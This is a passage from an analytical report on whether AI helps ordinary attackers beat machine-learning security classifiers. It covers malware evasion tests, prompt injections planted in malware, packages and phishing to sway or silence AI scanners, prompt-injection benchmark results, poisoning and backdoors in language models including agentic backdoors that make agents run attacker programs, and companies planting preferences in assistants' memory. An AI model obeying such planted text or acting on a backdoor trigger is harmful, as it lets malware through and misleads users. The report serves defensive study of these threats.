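The figures for altered malware are averages over four kinds of surrogate. An attacker who tested offline would have overestimated his success against the third and fourth products. Against the third, 52% of altered files got through offline but only 17% did when the product was connected. Against the fourth, the rate fell from 23% to almost zero. The products also downloaded updates when they connected, so the table does not separate the effect of the vendor's servers from that of newer updates. The first product was no better online, and altered files still evaded it about 40% of the time.

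Connected testing may also be less risky than it seems. Yuan and colleagues retested the 71 successful programs one to four weeks later, after giving each product a day to update itself, and 62 still worked. Kaspersky's product stopped five of the 13 that had first got past it, while three of the six products stopped none. If the vendors had learned anything from the first tests, most had not acted on it within a month. But vendors have little reason to examine a program that ran only a few times in a laboratory, and Sophos's head of AI had predicted quick blocking only for attacks used at scale.

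Premise 3 therefore holds for some detectors but not others. Money and computing power are no longer serious obstacles. Access is easy for antivirus products that anyone can install, harder for EDR, and mostly unavailable for filters that run on their owners' servers. The survey by Grosse and colleagues is a poor guide to products that attackers can run on their own machines.

### Whether an agent's trial and error is an optimized attack

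Not all of these experiments show optimized attacks. In BypassGym, an agent writes a program, learns whether it got past the detector, and tries again. The agent uses feedback but doesn't compute the detector's gradient, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call this optimization.

There is a case for calling an agent's search optimization, since a search does not need gradients, as MEME, GAMMA and Unit 42's procedure all show. If an agent chooses the next candidate, the attacker still ends up with a file fitted to one particular detector. It would be odd to call that file optimized if a simple algorithm had chosen the changes but not if a language model had.

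The case against calling this trial and error an optimized attack is that malware authors have always changed something, scanned the file and changed something else. If that counts, criminals have used optimized attacks for decades and there was never a gap for AI to close. An agent that receives only a "blocked" result has no score to improve, so it chooses its next change from general knowledge of evasion, as a human author would. In the benchmark, pass-or-fail feedback did not make the agents more successful, which supports this description.

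An attack counts as optimized here if the agent uses the results of its tests to choose its next change. Of the 71 successes in BypassGym, 58 came on the first test against the protected computer, so they didn't use feedback from the product. At most, the other 13 could be optimized attacks. The 58 were known techniques that an agent had combined competently and, in some cases, debugged on an unprotected machine.

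Outflank, by contrast, optimized its model against the product during training, using the product's alerts to determine how the model's weights changed. The gradients were those of the language model, and the detector's internals remained unknown. Once trained, the model writes each program in one pass. Someone who downloads it benefits from a search they did not run and could not have set up, much like a criminal who rents an expert's service.

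Under the broad definition, optimized attacks on common endpoint products are already nearly within an ordinary attacker's reach. Under the narrow one, AI has so far mainly improved simple attacks, which leaves less to gain from optimized ones. Both models in the feedback experiment succeeded in 14 of 18 runs (78%) with a single attempt at the target, so even an optimized attack that never failed would add only 22 percentage points. An attacker who must also avoid silent alerts has the most to gain from a real search, because many of those 14 programs may have caused such alerts, but this attacker also needs the kind of access that is hardest to get.

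## When the detector is itself a language model

AI can make an attack easier both by doing the attacker's work and by changing what he has to attack. Security companies increasingly have language models read suspicious code, emails and alerts, because a model can often work out what disguised code is for and explain it in plain English. A language model used this way is a security classifier that reads sentences, so an attacker can hide a sentence in his file stating that the code is safe. Researchers call this prompt injection, and trying it takes no mathematics, surrogate model or attack library.

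### Why hidden text can work

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a typical scanner, in which a program prompts the model to act as a malware analyst and then pastes in the suspicious file. The model processes everything as one stretch of text and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions from the file, so it may treat a sentence in the file as part of its instructions.

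This removes most of the problem-space difficulty. In the earlier toy example, the attacker could only add text, and even the maximum amount left his file above the threshold. When the detector is a language model, a few added words might be enough to change the verdict. The attacker can put them in a part of the program that never runs, so the malware still works, or in an email, in type too small for the victim to see.

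### Known attempts

In the earliest attempts, attackers asked the model to judge their code safe. In February 2024, somebody uploaded a fake add-on for a popular programming tool to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. The package included a sentence, with no function in the program, assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi Security, whose scanner examined the package in late 2025, reports that this sentence gave it away. By then the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available, according to The Hacker News (2025). The downloads don't show that the sentence fooled an AI scanner, because a package can stay on npm for years without one reading it.

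In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program with a message telling any AI to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message did not work on OpenAI's o3 or GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis. Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the malware "naive" but expected the methods to improve, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

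Phishers tried similar things. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) reported possible hidden prompts in a Gmail campaign that August. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, a fake Booking.com invoice sent on September 6 had hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. In December, Palo Alto Networks reported a scam page for "military glasses" whose hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. A heading in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but the text below it says Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

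By 2026, direct commands were rare in phishing emails. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, found them in less than 1% of the prompt injections they saw. Most attackers instead hid a long passage of harmless text, such as the small print of an Adidas newsletter or a scene from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott count this as indirect prompt injection, but the text contains no instructions. The passages resemble the office chatter that spammers pasted under advertisements for counterfeit watches, and might work just as well on an older statistical filter. Sublime's product caught both emails Bertiger and Wescott describe.

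In June 2026, the company reported a more elaborate campaign, which its product had also caught. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes hidden text that imitated browser data and an AI assistant's own notes, apparently so that a model would mistake it for its own reasoning. Scholten and Filar acknowledge that part of the text may have had another purpose, such as tracking which phishing kit sent the email.

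That same month, attackers may have tried to stop the model from answering at all. A campaign called Shai-Hulud had been spreading malware through public collections of free software since September 2025. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* reports that on June 8 a new wave called Hades infected 37 files in 19 Python packages, with text for AI scanners placed ahead of the malicious code. Analysts disagree about the text's purpose. The company StepSecurity, cited by Zscaler, understood it as a request to declare the code clean. Researchers at the company Socket, quoted by SC Media, thought it raised a subject so dangerous that a model would refuse to continue. A scanner that records a refusal as "nothing found" would let the malware through.

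Cohen, of the software security company JFrog, gave several general-purpose models a malware sample from the Shai-Hulud campaign that contained text meant to make a model refuse. Every Claude setup he tried refused. Gemini's chatbot caught the malware, but a safety filter blocked the answer when the model was called through its API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen processed the whole sample and reported both the malware and the planted text. When the filter blocked an answer, the model had often already begun to describe the malware correctly.

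The text affected some models, but it had no known effect on a security product. Socket's researchers pointed out that conventional detection methods still worked on the Hades files. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Fable stopped when one user gave it the file, but the site expects dedicated scanners to be better configured. A developer who casually asks a chatbot about a package is more exposed, if they take a refusal to mean that nothing is wrong.

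There seems to be no public report of hidden text getting malware or phishing past a deployed security product. But most reports of attempts come from companies that sell such products, and they write about what they caught, so a successful attempt would be less likely to become public.

### A simple attack on a new kind of classifier

These attacks are not sophisticated by the definition used here, even though their target is new, because no algorithm is known to have searched for the wording. The attackers made the texts up or copied them.

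Anyone can try such a trick, but it is "within reach" only if it works against a real, current target. Attackers have trouble getting access to one, and they usually can't tell whether a product uses a language model, which model it uses, or what instructions the model has. They can practice on a public chatbot, but Gemini's two results show that this may be a poor guide to what will work on the product.

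None of these attempts required the attacker to use AI either. If they became common and successful, it would be because defenders had added a weakness that a person with no skill could exploit. That would not support the premise that AI supplies the skill for optimized attacks.

Ordinary attackers could also share such a weakness more easily than most ways of evading a classifier. Many security products may depend on the same few models, so a text that fools one product might fool others, much as a Metasploit exploit works on every copy of a vulnerable program. A vendor can also fix the weakness centrally, and Cohen expects his own results to change as companies adjust their filters. On May 12, 2026, the group behind Shai-Hulud shared the worm's code publicly and announced a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. The text aimed at AI scanners appeared only in June, but anyone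 with a copy of an infected package can reuse it.

Prompt injection becomes an optimized attack when someone searches systematically for the wording, whether with algorithms like Claudini's or by testing versions on a model and building on the results. The known prompt injections written by criminals look like guesswork, although their wording alone can't prove it.

### The July 2026 comparison

General-purpose models have become much better at ignoring hidden instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares models on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes and other model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an AI agent comes across hidden instructions while doing ordinary work, such as programming or operating a computer. The researchers chose 1,130 attacks that people had devised against leading models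 and that worked on more than one of them.

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column applies the formula used earlier for Outflank's model. For GPT-5.6 Sol it gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or 37.6%, almost twice the measured figure. The formula likely overestimates because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one.

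Anthropic tested its own models without the extra safeguards that its products may have, and tested the others through public services that may have had some. This would tend to understate Claude's lead. But rankings vary from test to test. Anthropic found GPT-5.6 Sol more resistant than Terra and Luna, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. OpenAI's own tests put the three in the opposite order, with average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

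About eight months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on another Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and with ten attempts the rate rose to 33.6%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 measures progress, but the drop from Opus 4.5's rates to 2.0% doesn't, because the attacks were different. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the improvement as welcome in specific cases but prevention as impossible in general.

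None of these figures describes a security product. The attacks in Anthropic's comparison were meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. An attack on a scanner only has to produce a wrong verdict. As Bertiger and Wescott observe, that mistake is within the bounds of what the system is supposed to do, so training a model to resist strange commands may not help much.

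Refusals are an even clearer difference, because an agent that refuses to continue passes Anthropic's test by doing no harm, while a scanner that refuses may have failed. Cohen ran his tests before Anthropic published the Opus 5 results, but his tests show that a family of models can rank highly for resistance and still stop reading when an attacker wants it to.

Products may also use weaker models than the ones in the comparison, because they have to process so much material. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested models on injections found on real websites. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the page kept its structure. But unlike a bare model, a product can also check the sender and the links, run the file in isolation, and treat text addressed to an AI as suspicious, which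 is how Koi Security found the npm package.

### Whether hardening pushes attackers toward optimization

If models learn to ignore ordinary sentences, optimized wording becomes more valuable by comparison, as long as it still works.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice to improve its attacks. Shade had already been optimized on the same 40 programming scenarios with earlier models, and it was allowed 200 attempts at each.

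| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 with an added detector for injected instructions | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

A persistent optimized attacker could therefore still break a third of the scenarios. But Opus 5 resisted Shade far better than Opus 4.8, and Shade's success rate fell by a larger proportion than that of the fixed attacks in the July comparison. Hardening seems to have reduced the benefit of optimization as well, at least for an attacker who prepared on older models. One who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt, so few would get 200 attempts.

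Criminals have so far shown little sign of moving to optimization. Bertiger and Wescott suggest that attackers changed tactics because developers had defended against direct commands, but they switched to hidden newsletters and novels. Wescott told IT Brew that the attackers were "sort of poking the bear a little bit". The refusal trick was new, but a person could have written it in a few minutes.

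Google looked for prompt injections in an archive of the public web that adds two to three billion pages a month. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were mostly crude, and Google concluded that attackers were not yet using published research at scale. The search probably missed optimized text with unusual wording because it started from well-known phrases. The archive also leaves out most social media.

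Criminals did adopt one technique from prompt-injection research on a large scale, but for the older purpose of evading spam filters. Researchers had popularized a set of invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions to a model. On February 9, 2026, Microsoft (2026) recorded a jump in emails containing these characters, from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and later a peak of 2.37 million. Microsoft's analysts expected hidden instructions but found none in the messages they sampled. The senders were using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that the filters would not recognize them.

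Spammers have used other invisible characters to break up words for years. The new ones didn't help much against Microsoft, whose other layers of defense flagged over 99% of the messages. Use of the characters dropped sharply after May 15, while the wider phishing campaign continued without them.

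## Poisoning, where crude methods and packaged tools already work

Poisoning is slower and less certain than evading a spam filter, where a spammer who tries out invisible characters can see within hours whether his emails arrive. A poisoner has to get data into a training set, or into a source from which an AI system retrieves information, and the system's operators may filter it out. If the data stays in, he may wait months for them to train and release the next model. Even then he often can't see whether his data had any effect, because the model also learned from many other examples.

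A coding agent helps little with any of this. But poisoning can take less skill than evasion, since anyone can report an email as "not spam". Poisoning is therefore good evidence of what people do to machine-learning systems when lack of skill doesn't stop them.

### Crude and optimized poisoning

Crude poisoning relies on numbers. The attacker attaches false labels, files masses of false reports, or puts up pages with claims he wants a model to repeat. In optimized poisoning, an algorithm computes each sample to have the greatest effect. Formally, the attacker looks for the poison *P* that solves

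$$\max_{P} \; A(\theta_P), \qquad \text{where } \theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D \cup P).$$

Here *D* is the clean training data, *L* is the training error, *θ*ₚ is the weights that training produces from the clean and poisoned data together, and *A* measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. Every change to *P* changes the model, whereas in evasion the model stays the same while the attacker tries out changes. An exact search would therefore have to retrain the model at each step, so researchers use shortcuts, often worked out on a surrogate model.

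Optimized poison lets an attacker use fewer samples. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared it with crude poison on models that generate images from text. Corrupting what a model drew when asked for a dog took 500 to 1,000 crude samples, such as pictures of cats captioned as dogs, but fewer than 100 optimized ones. In one case, 50 optimized samples would probably make a leading model draw cows instead of cars.

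These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of images such models learn from, but the poison only has to outweigh the images of its own concept and of closely related ones. In a popular dataset of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of concepts have fewer than 240,000 images each.

Whether optimizing an attack is worthwhile depends on the cost of placing each sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude attack takes 1,000 samples and an optimized one takes 100. If each sample costs 10 cents to place, optimization saves $90, which is too little to justify hiring an expert. If each sample requires a stolen account worth $5, it saves $4,500. Optimization also helps when somebody checks the data, because crude samples, such as a cat captioned "dog", are easy to spot.

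### Attempts against security classifiers

Researchers worked out early how to poison spam filters. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) used SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter, to illustrate their taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The spammers Google caught used a much blunter method, flagging huge amounts of spam as "not spam" in the hope that Gmail's filter would learn from the reports (Bursztein, 2018, *Attacks against machine learning*). Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

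Elie Bursztein, who worked on the problem at Google, attributes such attempts to "some of the most advanced spammer groups". The method involves no machine learning but needs many accounts whose reports Google would count, so the groups' skill must have been in organization. Bursztein gives no figures on whether the filter got worse.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. The attack on the toy spam filter in the first section took 300 innocent messages. If the filter accepts at most five examples per account, the attacker needs 60 accounts. If it also gives new accounts little weight, the attacker needs old ones, which he has to buy or steal. Bursztein also recommends comparing each new model with the previous one and releasing it only if it still gets a fixed set of known examples right. These checks could keep a poisoned model out of use even after an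 attacker has planted his data.

People also use false reports against harmless content. In 2017, ordinary users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the rating of CNN's app. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google to sabotage a competitor.

In the second documented case against a security classifier, somebody uploaded altered ransomware to VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits McAfee's researchers with the discovery. According to the case description *VirusTotal Poisoning*, they noticed an unusual number of samples from one ransomware family within a short time. The files' code was 74 to 98% the same, and all had the same compile time, which pointed to a single original.

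Whoever did this only had to run metame, the existing code-rewriting program, which requires no knowledge of classifiers. The vendors' labels for the broken files show that bad data got into systems that security companies rely on, but nobody has shown that any product then missed real ransomware. A hobbyist trying out the tool would have left much the same traces as an attacker.

Experiments suggest that a more careful attacker could do worse damage through the same channel. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues slightly changed harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines would label them malicious. Many classifiers learn from those labels, so the false ones can spread to products the attacker never touched. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) found that mislabelled samples helped malware evade a classifier when they made up 0.5% of the training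 data. Most of the poisoning papers surveyed by Grosse and colleagues assumed 10 to 30%.

In both real cases, the attackers submitted their data through a channel meant to accept data from strangers. Email providers and antivirus companies depend on such channels to learn about new attacks, so they can't easily close them.

### The 250-document study

Language models take in data from strangers on a much larger scale. Pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, uses text that developers collect mostly from the public web. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

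Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The behavior was writing gibberish, which is harmless and which they could measure without further training.

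With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier work had assumed 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens comes to 260 million tokens. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, that would be

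$$\frac{260{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680} \approx 155{,}000 \text{ documents},$$

about 600 times as many as the attack needed.

A likely reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't dilute the poison. It would if the trigger were an ordinary word. If the toy spam filter had seen 10,000 messages containing "invoice" instead of 100, with the same 80% spam, the attacker's 300 messages would lower the spam share only to about 78%.

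General damage to a model also depends on the share of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that in a broad class of smooth models, the loss of quality grows with the square of the poisoned share, so halving that share cuts the damage to a quarter. In the language models trained for the paper, the loss also depended on the share, but with a different exponent. A fixed number of documents therefore seems to be enough for a narrow trick, while an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs far more.

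The study has several limits. Its largest model was small by commercial standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, which is the step an outsider would find hardest. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that attackers were already limited mainly by getting their data included, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer.

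### Whether the result holds for harmful behavior

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous behavior and included the later training. They pretrained three models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train each into an agent that operates a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

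Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that already appears on a particular company's computers. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
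|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure counts any success in 32 tries, so it may make the attack look more reliable than it is. If every try had the same chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, and *p* is only about 8%. The true average could be higher if some requests trigger the backdoor nearly every time and others never do. Even 8% could be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day.

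The bigger caveat is that these results required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as in the earlier study, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single run. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger with that few documents. Their work extends the 2025 result in one respect, since the backdoor survived realistic later training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for anything harmful.

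Backdoors also don't always survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. The same kind of training made almost no difference to the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. The two backdoors also had different effects, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

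Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and others, which found that planted content can make it through a realistic process for collecting web text. None of these experiments involved an outsider poisoning a commercial model.

### Nightshade and Glaze

Optimized poisoning reached people without machine-learning expertise before coding agents were of much use. In March 2023, a laboratory at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program for artists who don't want image generators to copy their style. The artist runs it on a picture before posting it. Glaze makes small, computed changes that people hardly notice, so that a model trained on the picture learns a different style. Nightshade, the optimized attack that Shan and colleagues had described, followed in early 2024. It is meant to corrupt the model for everyone who uses it.

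Nightshade was downloaded more than 250,000 times within five days of its release, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports that by March 2025 it had more than two million downloads and Glaze had more than five million. A few months later, the University of Cambridge put their combined downloads at almost nine million. Even if many of these downloads were updates or came from people who tried the program once, no toolkit for evasion attacks comes close.

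Shan and colleagues designed the attack for people with no access to the target. They assumed only that the attacker could post images and use an open-source image model as a surrogate. The program optimizes the poisoned images, which companies then collect for training when they scrape the web.

Download counts don't measure whether the tools work. The paper that introduced *Glaze* (2023) reported that its protection held up more than 85% of the time against various countermeasures. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple, widely available methods, such as enlarging the image, greatly weakened the popular protections. In its user study, people judged the resulting imitations, and every protection tested was easy to bypass.

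Because anyone can download the protection tools, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, could produce many protected images and train a model to recognize the changes. The model identified 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and could then remove the changes. The project page offers the code only to researchers, but by 2026 attackers didn't need it to attack many protections of this kind. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can remove a wide range of them, even when used by someone with little skill.

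Packaging therefore has a drawback for the attacker. When millions of people can download a tool, its opponents can use it to make unlimited examples to study. Its output also tends to have something in common, a problem that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos raised about malware tools. The drawback is greater for poisoning than for evasion, because the artist has to publish first. A company can examine the image years later with better software, and the artist can't change the copies the company has already collected.

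### Companies that plant preferences in AI assistants

In February, Microsoft (2026) described a cruder form of poisoning that had spread among ordinary businesses. Many AI assistants now remember things about a user from one conversation to the next. Some companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor might get slanted recommendations weeks later without knowing why.

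Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind among links in emails. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products. The sample included no criminals, though some forum users have also tried to influence chatbots.

The requests were plain sentences that needed no optimization. Microsoft attributes the practice's rapid spread to free, ready-made code and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to get noticed by AI. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce it in its own Copilot. The search covered only links in emails and started from telltale words, so the real number of companies is probably higher.

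| Case | Who did it | Method | How the data got in | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Organized spammers | Crude | Users' reports | None published |
| VirusTotal | Unknown | Crude, with an existing tool | Public uploads | Vendors labelled broken files as ransomware |
| Nightshade, from 2024 | Artists | Optimized, in a package | Their own published pictures | Works in experiments, but others can remove it |
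| AI assistants, reported 2026 | 31 companies | Crude, in a package | Links that visitors click | Varies by assistant |

### What criminal evasion lacks

Artists and marketing departments took up packaged attacks on machine learning, while criminals seem to have left packaged evasion alone. Artists and criminals both had a strong motive, but criminals had a better alternative. Chicago magazine describes how the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski searched for his own name and found AI imitations. Shan and colleagues point out that an artist could otherwise only ask companies not to scrape his work, and they could ignore him. A phisher, who is after money, can simply blur a logo. In the earlier condition for switching, *p*ₛ is close to zero for the artist and perhaps 50% for the phisher, so the artist had reason to try even an unreliable optimized attack, while the phisher might not gain enough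 from a good one to switch.

Crude poisoning was no use to artists either, because an illustrator can't fill a portfolio with mislabelled pictures, such as cats labelled as dogs. Optimization met their need for pictures that look right to customers but mislead models trained on them.

Ease of use also mattered. Glaze takes a picture and returns an altered one, and the website plugins take even less effort. SecML Malware also returns a working file, but its user still has to find out which security product the target uses and whether the file gets past it.

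Artists can't tell whether the protection works, and they don't need to. It takes a few minutes per picture, and they see no loss if it fails. This helps explain why downloads stayed high after Hönig and colleagues had shown how weak the protection was. A criminal, by contrast, notices within a day when his malware stops getting through, and he stops paying for the tool. The lack of feedback that makes poisoning hard to get right also lets a poisoning tool stay popular after it stops working. The companies in Microsoft's report get some feedback, since they can try a button on their own assistants, but they can't see what it did to a visitor's.

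The last difference is legal risk. An artist may alter his own pictures, and CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls the companies' practice "currently legal". The makers of such tools can therefore advertise, publish updates and talk to journalists. Someone who sells malware that evades a named product has to find customers without drawing the attention of the police or the vendor. Crime-as-a-service shows this is possible, but a free download with millions of users would be hard to keep going.

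### How much AI automation changes

AI can automate making the poison. In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent chose the trigger, wrote the poisoned examples, checked them and ran the training. With 200 examples, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time. On one Llama model, the agent scored 96%, about the same as older methods with hand-made triggers, which scored between 95% and 99%. The agent's advantage was that its examples looked more natural. But the 200 examples made up a fifth of the training data, and the attacker controlled the training, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part, which is getting enough poisoned examples into a model that someone else trains.

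AI makes the clearest difference in the volume of text an attacker can produce. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles to help the backdoor carry over to new situations. Half a million documents of about 200 tokens each come to roughly 75 million words. A person writing 5,000 words a day would need 41 years to produce that much, while a language model could do it for about $1,500 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. But the 250 documents in the earlier study were scraps of existing text followed by random tokens, which a short program can produce without AI.

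So far, though, nobody who poisoned a real system seems to have been short of material. The spammers needed accounts that Google trusted, the artists needed companies to keep scraping their pictures, and the 31 companies needed visitors to click. People tried poisoning when they had that kind of access and a reason to use it, and only the few who built Glaze and Nightshade needed machine-learning skill. The clearest effect of general-purpose AI on these tools has been to make their protection easier to remove.

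This could change if agents also supply the access. An agent that writes half a million documents might also run the websites that publish them, or make thousands of email accounts look like real people's for long enough that their reports count. This would require patience and money more than mathematical skill, and the spammers who targeted Gmail in 2017 already had some patience and money.

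## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

Artists started using Nightshade within days of its release, although few knew machine learning. Premise 5 of the argument is that criminals will likewise adopt optimized attacks on security classifiers once those attacks pay better than simple tricks. Investigators have looked for signs of this on crime forums, in the records of security products, and in the tools and AI conversations of individual attackers.

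### What criminals write about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied how people on crime forums talk about AI and what they use it for. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums on hacking, fraud, stolen accounts and similar subjects. They searched it for AI-related words and kept threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 10, 2025. This left 97,895 threads, and two of the researchers read 3,203 of them closely.

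The researchers read 300 threads from a random sample spread over time and forums, 300 from a sample spread over topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. The model labelled 106 threads as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, but the researchers found that such specific labels were almost always wrong. The model's selection was also misleading because it consisted largely of long discussions about coding, while the other two samples showed that most people on the forums used AI for other things.

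Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of anyone using a language model to make a remote-access trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of a victim's computer) harder to detect. Nor did they find any of language models discovering new software flaws or meaningfully improving malware. People did try, and in early 2025 one user posted instructions for getting a well-known disguise tool past Windows Defender with help from the chatbot DeepSeek R1. A more experienced user replied that if malware authors worked like this, a threat analyst would need to work only an hour a day.

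Beginners got little out of the coding assistants. Users with some experience told them they needed to know what to ask for and recognize wrong answers. Most beginners were better served by ready-made scripts, which forum members sell, or give away once the scripts stop working well. Products advertised as AI for criminals, such as WormGPT, attracted many requests for free access but few reports of anyone doing anything useful with them. In 2024, people who said they had developed one such product complained about the press coverage, writing that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT.

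People who could already program were more satisfied, reporting that AI saved them time on ordinary tasks, often in a legitimate job or hobby project. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI enhances existing skill more than it makes up for a lack of it.

That conclusion weakens the argument about classifiers less than it seems to, because an ordinary attacker, as defined earlier, lacks expertise in machine learning but may be a good programmer. The forum members who gained from coding assistants are therefore ordinary attackers too, and the best placed to direct an agent through an optimized attack. None of them reported doing so. The search terms included "machine learning" and "model", so a thread about training a surrogate would probably have appeared in the collection.

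The random sample alone can't rule out a few such threads. If 1% of the collection, or about 980 threads, had contained a credible account of AI-assisted evasion, the chance of missing all of them in 300 random threads would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Judging from the sample, probably no more than about 1% of the threads contained one. The true upper limit is probably much lower, because the language model's selection favored threads of this kind and one of the researchers went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

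### Evasion without malware

The forum members who got the most from AI were running low-profit schemes that depend on volume, such as websites filled with text to attract advertising, fake social media accounts and romance scams. They also have to evade detectors, because search engines demote mass-produced pages and social networks ban accounts that behave like bots. Long before ChatGPT, forum members had learned to make automated activity look irregular and human, and they now use language models to vary the text on their accounts and websites.

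Hughes and colleagues regard this as one of the more important uses they found, though it still takes a lot of human work. Ordinary attackers are using AI to help them evade a classifier, but they adjust the output by judgment and learn whether they guessed right from bans and falling traffic. In terms of the earlier comparison, AI has made the simple attack work better, which raises *p*ₛ and leaves less for an optimized attack to add.

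The forums also suggest that most of these people were held back by difficulty making money rather than by a lack of skill. They complained that advertising income was falling, victims had become suspicious and too many competitors were doing the same thing. A better way to evade detectors would help them little if they still couldn't make money afterwards.

### How the forums changed in 2026

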